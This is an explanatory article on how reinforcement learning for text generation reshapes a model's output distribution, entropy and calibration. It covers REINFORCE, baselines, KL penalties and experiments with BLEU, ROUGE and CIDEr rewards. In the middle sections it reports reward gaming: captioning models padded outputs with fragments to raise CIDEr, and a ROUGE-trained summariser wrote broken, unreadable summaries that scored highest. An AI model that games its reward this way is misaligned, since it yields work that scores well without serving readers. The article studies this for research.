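# Reinforcement learning for text generation and its effect on a model's output distribution

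## How text generators are trained and what their probabilities mean

Reinforcement learning for text generation trains a language model on scores for the texts it writes. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every text it could produce in reply to an input, and the full set of those probabilities is its output distribution. The older method, likelihood training, adjusts the network to make example texts by human writers more probable. Reinforcement learning does not require example texts. The model writes a text, a scoring rule assigns it a number (the reward), and the training program shifts probability towards texts that score well. Researchers used reinforcement learning for translation and summarisation in the 2010s, and most large language models now go through some form of it.

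Reward training makes high-scoring texts more probable, so other texts must become less probable. Some of those are bad, but others may be just as good as the high-scoring ones. A model's probabilities also carry information about how uncertain it is, so reward training could change both the variety of its outputs and the reliability of its confidence.

### From token probabilities to whole texts

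A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands or more. At each step, the network reads the input and everything written so far (the prefix) and computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a special token that ends the text. As Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

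Suppose someone asks about tomorrow's weather and, to keep the sum short, every answer has three tokens. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "will" 0.5 after "It", and "rain" 0.25 after "It will". Then

P("It will rain") = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625

or one in sixteen. Suppose also that "Rain" has a probability of 0.4 as the first token, followed by "is" at 0.5 and "likely" at 0.8. That answer has a probability of 0.16. If "It", "will" and "rain" each lead at their own step, a program that always takes the top token (greedy decoding) writes "It will rain" and misses an answer more than twice as probable. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this a search error. The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, so that over many runs each answer turns up as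 often as its probability says. Many applications sample at a "temperature" below 1, a setting that sharpens every step in favour of the tokens already ahead.

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is goes by the name of entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Four answers at 0.25 each have an entropy of 2 bits. Give one of them 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. If one answer has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Whether a low figure is a fault depends on the question. When only one of the four answers is correct, 0.24 bits is what a user would want; when all four are equally good, it is a case of mode collapse. The formula applies to a single next token or to whole texts, and the entropy over whole texts is the sum of the next-token entropies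 along the way, averaged over the prefixes the model itself produces.

### Likelihood training and two complaints against it

Likelihood training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For an example text with tokens w₁ to w_T, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

For the training example "It will rain", the losses on the three tokens are 1, 1 and 2 bits, for a total of 4 bits, which equals −log₂(1/16). The correction at each position is the target minus the model's probabilities, where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. "Rain", at 0.25, gets a correction of +0.75, and every other token gets a negative correction equal in size to its own probability. The method is efficient because every token of every example provides a correction. A model trained only in this way, on a large body of text, is called a base model.

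Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, made two criticisms that became the standard case for reinforcement learning. One is that the network always reads a correct prefix from a human text during training, but in use it reads its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data. One mistake can then lead to another. They named this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

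The mismatch follows from how the model is trained, but measuring its harm takes experiments. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) describes a test in which a likelihood-trained model continued 100-word prefixes. These were real text, the model's own output, real text with the words shuffled, or random words. If errors compounded, the text following the shuffled and random prefixes should have kept getting worse, but the model tended to recover. However, the researchers judged the text by eye and tested only one kind of model, and the result doesn't rule out a slower drift.

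Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found such a drift in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution as a model continued its own text, and compared it with the model's loss on human text at the same position. The two should match if the model's writing is statistically like human writing. They tested base models from four families, with roughly 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly over the length of the text, while entropy on the models' own text kept rising. This mismatch was barely smaller in larger models for Wikipedia passages and stories. At the rate they estimate for text, cutting it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. For programming problems, the mismatch shrank moderately as models got larger.

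Their explanation is that human text contains many tokens that appear only once in the training data. Sampling eventually picks one of these, and the text that follows goes wrong. Such tokens are less common in code. The result supports the original complaint over the 2019 reply, at least for long samples drawn without sharpening, although rising entropy is only indirect evidence that the text is getting worse.

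The other complaint is that the loss differs from the scores evaluators care about. BLEU, the traditional score for translation, takes the runs of one, two, three and four words in an output and finds what share of each also occurs in a reference translation. It combines the four shares by a geometric mean and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries, and ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that the output contains. Take the reference "the cat sat on the mat" and the output "the cat lay on the mat". Three of the five pairs survive, so ROUGE-2 is 0.6. BLEU on this one sentence is zero, because no run of four words matches. (Evaluators normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which softens this.)

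Ordinary gradient training cannot optimise such scores directly because they provide no useful gradient. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every word of the greedy output the same, so the score does not change. When a word does change, the score jumps. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, add that a document has many valid summaries, and that ROUGE partly allows for this, unlike the word-by-word loss.

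### Generation as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For text generation, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) defines the state as the input plus the text so far and the action as the next token, with a reward of zero until the text is complete. *Back to Basics* (2024) simplifies this by treating the whole text as a single action with a single reward. The two views give the same update for the basic algorithm, because the logarithm of a product of token probabilities is the sum of their logarithms.

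The aim is to maximise the expected reward of the model's own samples. Write θ for the network's weights, p(y) for the probability of text y under those weights, R(y) for its reward, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises a quantity fastest. Then

J(θ) = Σ p(y) R(y)

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

The last step uses the fact that ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p (with natural logarithms). This rearrangement makes the method usable. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible texts of 20 words, too many to sum over. But the final expression is an average of R(y) ∇log p(y) over texts drawn from the model, and an average can be estimated from a few samples. The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples a text, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score.

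The formula does not contain the gradient of R, because the weights affect how often the model generates a given text but not the score that text receives. The reward therefore need not be differentiable, and can be BLEU, a person's rating or the result of a software test. The term ∇log p(y) is the gradient that likelihood training would use if y were an example text, so reward training in this basic form is likelihood training on the model's own outputs, each weighted by its reward. This also removes the exposure mismatch, because the model trains on prefixes it generated itself.

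The weakness of this method is that its updates are noisy. Suppose a model can write only text A, with reward 10, or text B, with reward 11. Each has probability 0.5, and a single weight sets the log-odds of B against A. A sample of B gives an update of 11 × 0.5 = +5.5, and a sample of A gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average, +0.25, correctly favours B, but each single update is at least twenty times as large, and half of them point the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward removes this noise without changing the average, because B then gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and A gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25.

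Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the reward does not change the average gradient. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this. The subtraction removes b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) from the gradient, which equals b ∇Σ p(y). This is zero because probabilities always sum to one. The baseline can be a moving average of past rewards, as in *Back to Basics*, or a small predictor of the reward, as in the work of Ranzato and colleagues. Another common choice, which Lambert describes, is the average reward of the other samples for the same input. A baseline does change what happens to individual texts. Without one, any text with a positive reward gains probability just because it was sampled, at the expense of texts that were not.

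REINFORCE also needs a good starting model. Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to converge in a reasonable time from a random network, which almost never produces text worth rewarding. They started from a likelihood-trained model, which is also the usual practice today. Reward training therefore reshapes an existing distribution, and text that the starting model would almost never produce has little chance of earning a reward.

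### Two directions of comparison

Describing how far training has moved a distribution takes a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is zero when p and q agree, and it depends on which of them comes first. Suppose people answer a question with A half the time and B half the time, while a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The forward divergence, with people first, is 0.74 bits, and the reverse divergence, with the model first, is 0.53 bits. If the model instead gives B a probability of zero, the forward divergence is infinite, because people sometimes give an answer the model never produces. The reverse divergence is only 1 bit, because the model always answers A, which people also do half the time.

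The cross-entropy loss on human text equals the entropy of that text plus the forward divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Training cannot change the entropy of human text, so likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to text that people write. Cao and colleagues therefore use a model's loss on human documents as a measure of its diversity. In their comparison, instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, had lower entropy and a higher loss on human text than their base versions. The size of the change varied between model families.

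The plain reward objective contains neither divergence, so it has no term that favours coverage. Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference model. The penalty is a divergence with the current model as its first argument. Korbak and colleagues proved that maximising reward with this penalty is equivalent to minimising a reverse divergence to a target that combines the reference model with the reward.

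*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a bound under which a model's entropy over a long text can, in the worst case, be far off, however small its divergence per token.

### Calibration

Entropy describes the spread of the probabilities, while calibration measures whether they are right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, define a model as well calibrated if, for every value of t, a fraction t of the answers it holds with confidence t are correct. Such a model is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. They also separate confidence, which concerns one specific answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers. A model asked to name a cat should be very uncertain in this sense, and that uncertainty is not an error.

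The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) explains it, one sorts the answers into bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where bin m holds n_m of the n answers. Say a model gives 100 answers. It holds 60 of them at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 75% and a gap of 0.15. It holds the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 70% and a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Because the formula takes absolute values, overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another.

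A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Where to read a model's uncertainty

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure, and there are three ways to get one from a text generator. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, compares what each requires. Token probabilities require one run of the model and access to the numbers the network computes. Agreement among repeated samples doesn't require that access, but it takes one run per sample. Stated confidence, a probability the model writes beside its answer, takes one run and doesn't require access to the network's numbers.

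The probability of a token sequence depends on how the answer is worded. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer, but they are different token sequences, so the probability is split between them. Measuring agreement among samples avoids this problem if the researcher groups the samples by meaning before counting.

A model's token probabilities can differ from the agreement among its answers to the same question. For example, a model that reasons at length before answering might reach 12 in six runs out of ten and 15 in the other four. By the end of each run, the reasoning almost determines the answer, so the answer's token probability may be 0.99. Only the agreement across runs, which is 0.6, shows that the model is uncertain.

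When a model says it is 90% confident in an answer, that figure is itself generated text, and nothing in the arithmetic of generation ties it to how often the model would give that answer. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model is told that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model can repeat the figure correctly while its own token probabilities for heads and tails fail to match it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token-probability confidence and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in stronger models.

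It is not settled which reading deserves more trust, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, another favored token probabilities for less common questions, and a third favored agreement over stated confidence. The paper adds that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are identical. Anyone who claims that training "harms calibration" therefore has to specify which reading they mean.

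Training can also improve the confidence figure a model reports without much effect on its distribution over answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) contrasts methods that do this with its own method, which reshapes the distribution by rewarding each sampled answer for both its correctness and its consistency with the other samples. This method doesn't train the model to report its confidence.

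### What has served as the reward

The first rewards for neural text generators were scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text and so need one for every input. Ranzato and colleagues used such scores in 2015, and Paulus and colleagues later used them for longer summaries.

The next kind of reward came from human preferences. Lambert traces the main line of this work to 2017, when researchers trained game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips. In 2019 researchers applied the idea to language models. People compare outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. The method was then used for summarisation and, in 2022, for InstructGPT, a model for following instructions in general. ChatGPT's makers said they had used the same methods.

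Verifiable rewards replace the learned judge with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or testing whether a program works. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used them in a small final stage with about 10,000 prompts. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used them as the main reward in a large training run, then added a final round that mixed them with preference rewards. Several published recipes from 2026 train one specialist model per field this way, then train a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Lambert notes that many runs with verifiable rewards also switch off the KL penalty, the term that holds a model close to its reference.

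## Training experiments with BLEU and ROUGE as the reward

From 2015 onwards, researchers trained translation, captioning and summarisation models directly on the metrics used to evaluate them, such as BLEU and ROUGE. The score they trained on almost always went up. It is less clear whether the texts got better for readers, and few of these researchers examined how training changed the rest of the output distribution.

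### MIXER: handing over the sentence in stages

Ranzato and colleagues use perplexity to show how much it helps to start from a likelihood-trained model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words over which a model spreads its probability at each step. An untrained network has a perplexity close to the size of the vocabulary, about 10,000. One of their likelihood-trained models had a perplexity of 50.

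Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts from such a model and replaces likelihood training with REINFORCE a few words at a time. For newspaper headlines the schedule was:

1. Train on the reference headlines by likelihood for 20 passes over the data.
2. For five more passes, keep likelihood training for all but the last two words of each headline. The model samples the ending itself, and REINFORCE trains it on the score of the finished headline.
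3. Every five passes, lengthen the sampled part by two words, until the model writes the whole headline.

With headlines capped at 15 words, the switch from likelihood training to sampling takes eight stages. In the sampled part, each word gets the correction it would get in likelihood training, multiplied by the reward minus a baseline. If the headline scores 0.30, the baseline is 0.20 and the sampled word had a probability of 0.25, the correction is (0.30 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.075.

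Mixing the two losses without the gradual handover did not get training started from a random network. With it, MIXER had the best score on all three tasks:

| Task | Score | Likelihood | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

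Data as Demonstrator, an older remedy for exposure bias, sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training instead of the correct one, but the target is still the next word of the reference. Because it changes the model's input and not the loss, comparing it with MIXER helps to separate the two complaints about likelihood training. In translation it achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain, which suggests that exposure bias was most of the problem there. For headlines it lowered the score, so MIXER's gain must have come from something else, presumably the reward. The comparison doesn't separate the two cleanly, because Data as Demonstrator can set wrong targets. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

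The gains did not always carry over to other scores. A headline model trained on ROUGE-2 got a BLEU score of 5.80, well below the 8.16 of the likelihood-trained model, while one trained on BLEU got 9.32. The drop is probably because extra words lower BLEU but not ROUGE-2. The model trained on BLEU still beat the likelihood-trained model on ROUGE-2, with a score of 15.1.

### Self-critical training

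MIXER has to learn its baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used a baseline that needs no learning. For each image the model writes two captions, one by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and a scoring program grades both. The update multiplies the gradient of the sampled caption's log-probability by

r(sample) − r(greedy)

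Training uses the greedy caption's score as the baseline, making samples that score higher more probable and samples that score lower less probable. The baseline requires only one extra run of the model, and the greedy caption is what a user of the finished system would get.

At the start of training, most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption, so most updates lowered the probability of the captions the model had just sampled. This made the updates noisier than with a learned baseline during the first pass over the data, but after that they were generally less noisy.

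Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr as the reward, a captioning score that compares an output with several human captions and gives more weight to informative words. Their simplest model scored 90.9 with likelihood training, 101.9 with MIXER without a baseline, 104.9 with MIXER and its learned baseline, and 106.3 with self-critical training. Most of the gain came from training on the reward, and the choice of baseline added a few points. They also found that captioning did not need MIXER's gradual switch from likelihood to reward training, provided training began from a likelihood-trained model.

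When the experiment was repeated with other rewards, each reward gave the best result on its own score. Training on CIDEr also improved all the other scores. Training on METEOR, another overlap score, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3.

Models also exploited CIDEr, despite its safeguards against padding. In early runs, much of the improvement in score came from captions containing fragments such as "with a" or "and a". Rennie and colleagues fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence token as a word. A caption that stops in the middle of a phrase then loses reward because its ending doesn't match those of human captions.

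The greedy baseline was popular for some years. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced it with the average reward of the other samples for the same image and got better results with no extra computation.

### Summaries of news articles

Headlines and captions are about ten words long. Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce applied self-critical training to summaries of whole news articles. The summaries averaged about 50 tokens, and the articles more than 600. Models of the time tended to repeat themselves when writing summaries this long.

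Paulus and colleagues addressed this partly by adding two forms of attention to the network, which they call intra-attention. Attention computes a weighted average over parts of a text, so that the network can draw on the relevant parts when it picks the next word. One form divides the weight of each article token by the weight it received at earlier steps, which steers the summary towards parts of the article it has not yet covered. The other computes its average over the summary written so far.

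Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed (Cao, 2021, *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*). For "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the mat", that sequence is "the cat on the mat", which has five words. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing by the length of the output gives precision. Both are 5/6 here, so their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is also 5/6. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries then nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

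Suppose the model samples a summary with a ROUGE-L of 0.41, while its greedy summary for the same article scores 0.36. The self-critical loss is

L_reward = (0.36 − 0.41) × Σ log p(sampled token) = −0.05 × Σ log p(sampled token)

Training lowers this loss by raising the log-probability of the sampled summary. The loss is the same as the likelihood loss, except that it uses the sample instead of the reference and has one-twentieth of the weight. If the sample had scored 0.31, the sign would flip and training would make the sample less probable.

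Paulus and colleagues expected that a model trained only on ROUGE might learn to raise the score without writing better summaries. They therefore also trained a model on a mixture of the two losses:

L_mixed = γ L_reward + (1 − γ) L_likelihood, with γ = 0.9984

The likelihood term has more influence than its coefficient of 0.0016 suggests, because the reward loss is also multiplied by a small factor, the difference between two ROUGE scores. In the example, the sampled summary has a weight of 0.9984 × 0.05 ≈ 0.050, and the reference summary's weight of 0.0016 is about 3% of that. The ratio rises to 16% when the two scores differ by only 0.01, and when they are equal only the likelihood term remains. If training concentrates the model's probability on its greedy summary, most samples will score about the same as that summary, and the likelihood term, which trains the model towards human text,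 will then have relatively more influence.

Human summaries in these datasets almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice, so at test time the decoding program also assigned zero probability to any token that would complete such a repeat.

The results below compare the three versions of the model on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For the ratings, five raters scored each summary of 100 randomly chosen articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

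| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores was by far the least readable. On *New York Times* articles, ROUGE-1 was 44.26 for the model trained on likelihood, 47.22 for the one trained on reward, and 47.03 for the one trained on a mixture of the two, so the mixed loss scored only slightly lower than reward alone. Paulus and colleagues collected no readability ratings for that dataset.

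One of their examples, a summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of a Grand Prix, shows what the raters objected to. The reward-trained model's summary begins well but then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Single words separated by full stops follow. This summary has the highest ROUGE-1 score of the three, at 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

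Adding a sentence fragment can raise an output's F1 score. If an output of n words shares m words with a reference of r words, F1 equals 2m / (n + r). Adding one more word raises the expected score whenever the chance that it matches is greater than half the current F1. At a score of 0.4, a word needs only a better than one-in-five chance of appearing in the reference, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. In a story about Formula 1, the words in "Lewis Hamilton has" would probably meet that threshold.

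The mixed model's lead over likelihood training in the ratings is about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, for 100 articles and without error margins, so it is much less certain than the large drop in readability under pure reward training. Raters judged readability and relevance but not accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Button story is in complete sentences, but one of them describes Button as somebody's team-mate in eleven races in Bahrain, which is not in the article.

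The ban on repeated sequences also helped all three models by an unknown amount. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) trained a different summariser with the same mixed loss and γ but without the ban. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, 66.82% of the five-word sequences in its summaries were repeats. Their network lacked the intra-attention, so the figure does not apply directly to the three models, but the mixed loss clearly does not prevent repetition by itself.

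The size of the ROUGE gain also varies. In *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, Jiang and Bansal (2018) applied a mixed loss of this kind to another summariser. ROUGE-1 rose only from 39.22 to 39.59 on the same news dataset, but from 37.15 to 39.92 on a smaller dataset that the model had not trained on.

### Google's translation system

Mixing the losses was an idea that Paulus and colleagues took from machine translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the model Google built to replace its older phrase-based system. Wu, Schuster and colleagues trained the model by likelihood until it stopped improving, then continued with the sum of the expected reward and 0.017 times the likelihood objective. That is about ten times the relative weight that Paulus and colleagues later gave to likelihood.

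BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a substitute called GLEU. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, then divides that count by the total number of runs in the output or the reference, whichever total is larger. The cat sentence has nine matching runs out of 18, so its GLEU is 0.5, although its BLEU is zero. The baseline was the average reward of 15 samples.

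Reward training raised a single model's BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French translation. On English to German, the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set, although it rose by about 0.4 on the tuning data.

Better decoding could have produced some of the French gain. Wu and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step instead of only the top one, and adjusted its ranking to correct for length and for untranslated parts of the source. On the tuning data, reward training added 1.7 BLEU points without those adjustments but only 0.8 with the best settings for each model.

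Human raters then compared translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. These came from a combination of eight French models, before and after reward training:

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Likelihood, then mixed loss | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating did not improve. Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. Their data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

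### What happened to the probabilities

All the scores and ratings so far are for one output per input, chosen by greedy decoding or beam search. They would be the same whether training led the model to give that output nearly all its probability or left it with dozens of good alternatives.

The most useful evidence comes from image captioning. Rennie and colleagues plotted the entropy of the next-word distribution during reward training to compare two baselines, but they did not discuss what the curves mean for variety. The log-probabilities they printed beside sample captions are more informative. For an ordinary photograph of a bird, a set of four likelihood-trained models and a set of four reward-trained models had the same top caption, "a white bird flying over a body of water". Its average probability per word was 0.63 after likelihood training and 0.98 after reward training, which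 raises the probability of the whole nine-word caption from 1 or 2% to roughly 80%.

Reward training also made models more confident in some wrong captions. Another photograph shows a red car standing in water, and the simpler captioning models got it wrong under both kinds of training. After likelihood training, the top caption described a person on a boat, with an average probability of 0.43 per word. After reward training, it described a man riding a boat, with an average of 0.88. Rennie and colleagues write that reward-trained models with attention describe images more accurately and with higher confidence, and both seem to be true of their examples. But in the simpler models, confidence also rose where accuracy did not. These few pictures were chosen as illustrations, so they only hint at an effect on calibration, which none of these early experiments measured.

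Beam search results indirectly suggest the same concentration of probability. Beam search raised the CIDEr score of the simplest likelihood-trained captioning model from 90.9 to 94.0, but it made no difference after reward training. Reward training may have left little probability for the alternatives that beam search explores. Another possible explanation is that self-critical training, which always compares samples with the greedy caption, improves greedy decoding.

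Even with a full set of entropy measurements, it would be hard to tell whether a narrower distribution came from reinforcement learning itself or from a reward that favours one good answer over others. The summarisation and translation experiments compared each output with a single reference (the captioning dataset has five per image). If an article supports ten good summaries and the reference resembles one of them, the other nine earn less, and training makes them less probable. These experiments do not address the mathematical question of which distribution earns the most reward in principle.

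The models also differed from current ones. They were recurrent networks, which read and write text one token at a time while updating an internal state, and had 128 to 1,024 units per layer. Researchers trained each from scratch for a single task, so none had the broad range of possible outputs that a base model gets from training on a large body of text.

Rennie's and Paulus's groups both fed the model its own previous word up to 25% of the time during likelihood training, which already reduces exposure bias. Their gains from reward training are therefore over a stronger baseline than plain likelihood training.

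### Overlap rewards since then

Most later work replaced word overlap with learned scores. Li and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares a separate language model's internal representations of the words in the output and the reference, so synonyms also raise the score. Human judges found the resulting news summaries more fluent than those of the mixed ROUGE model in 54.0% of comparisons and less fluent in 31.7%. The BERTScore model needed no likelihood term, and its share of repeated five-word sequences was 22.03%, compared with 66.82%.

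*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model to translate between Chinese and English with different rewards. With BLEU as the reward, the model's BLEU score for Chinese to English rose from 18.23 to 23.56, but its score on COMETKiwi, a metric trained on human judgements, fell from 68.27 to 65.35. Both scores rose for English to Chinese. With COMETKiwi as the reward, the Chinese-to-English COMETKiwi score reached 71.66.

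Some learned scores need no reference. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained translation models using only source sentences and improved on the starting model in all 13 target languages. Like Feng and colleagues, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common algorithm. It samples several outputs per input, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Later in training, the rewards within a group became nearly identical. The samples may have become nearly identical too, or they may have differed in ways the reward did not measure.

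*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to BLEU as a reward, using it to train general instruction-following models with reference answers from existing datasets. Its 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a learned reward model. The paper credits stronger base models, better references and better algorithms with preventing the problems seen in earlier attempts.

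After Chang and colleagues trained their models with BLEU as the reward, 51.6% of the smaller model's replies and 27.1% of the larger one's began with "Certainly!". The word was rare in the base models' replies and appeared in under 1% of the references, so it probably earned little reward. With the learned reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!", at 70.6% and 35.2%. Chang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning amplifies slight preferences already present in the base model. A second base model, from the Llama family, did not develop the habit. The benchmark replies came from greedy decoding. If the replies counted here did too, the percentages show how often "Certainly!" became the most probable opening, but not how much probability the other openings kept.

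## Theory: which output distribution earns the most reward

The early experiments could not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of a narrow reward. Mathematics can help separate them by showing exactly which distribution would score best under a given objective, though this leaves open whether training would reach it.

### A question with two reference answers

Suppose a question comes up many times in the training data. The reference answer is X in 60% of cases and Y in the other 40%, and nothing in the input shows which it will be. A model gives X probability p and Y probability 1 − p.

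Likelihood training maximises the average log-probability of the reference answer:

0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)

The derivative, 0.6/p − 0.4/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.6, so the best model reproduces the frequencies in the data. Its average loss is 0.97 bits. At p = 0.99 the average loss would be 2.67 bits, because the loss on each Y would be 6.6 bits. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* for models that find paths through a graph. At the likelihood optimum, the probability of each next step equals its share of the training examples with the same current position and destination.

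Now suppose the model instead earns a reward of 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Expected reward rises linearly with p up to p = 1. A model that always answers X earns 0.60 on average, while one that samples X and Y with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 earns 0.52.

Both models always answer X under greedy decoding, so both are right 60% of the time. But the likelihood optimum gives X a probability of 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated, while the reward optimum gives it a probability of 1, which is 40 percentage points too high even though the reward contained no mistakes.

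When the reward gives partial credit, the likelihood optimum and the reward optimum can also have different top answers. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction*, explain this with the Bayes decision rule, which picks the output with the highest reward averaged over the possible references. Suppose the reference is A in 40% of cases, B in 30% and C in 30%. An exact match scores 1, and B and C are near-paraphrases that score 0.8 against each other and 0 against A. The likelihood optimum has A as its top answer, but A earns an average of only 0.4, while B and C each earn 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54. Reward training is better here if the aim is to produce one output that scores well.

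### The optimum without a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the general argument that expected reward is highest only when the texts with the highest reward have all the probability. This is because expected reward is an average of the texts' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and any probability on a lower-reward text reduces that average. If one text is best, the optimal model always writes that text and has zero entropy.

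If several texts tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the same expected reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this fact. If a problem has fifty equally correct solutions, a model that always writes the same one is optimal, and so is a model that writes each 2% of the time. In this case, maximizing reward alone neither requires nor prevents collapse onto one solution.

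Korbak and colleagues distinguish this collapse from two better-known failures of reinforcement learning. One is poor exploration, where the model never samples the best texts and so never learns about them. Yet even if training drew its samples uniformly from all possible texts, the optimum would be the same. The other is a reward that fails to capture what people want. But even a perfect reward gives some text the top score, and few users would want a model that can write only that text. (They also cite the degraded summaries of Paulus and colleagues as an example of collapse, although the flaws of ROUGE are enough to explain those.)

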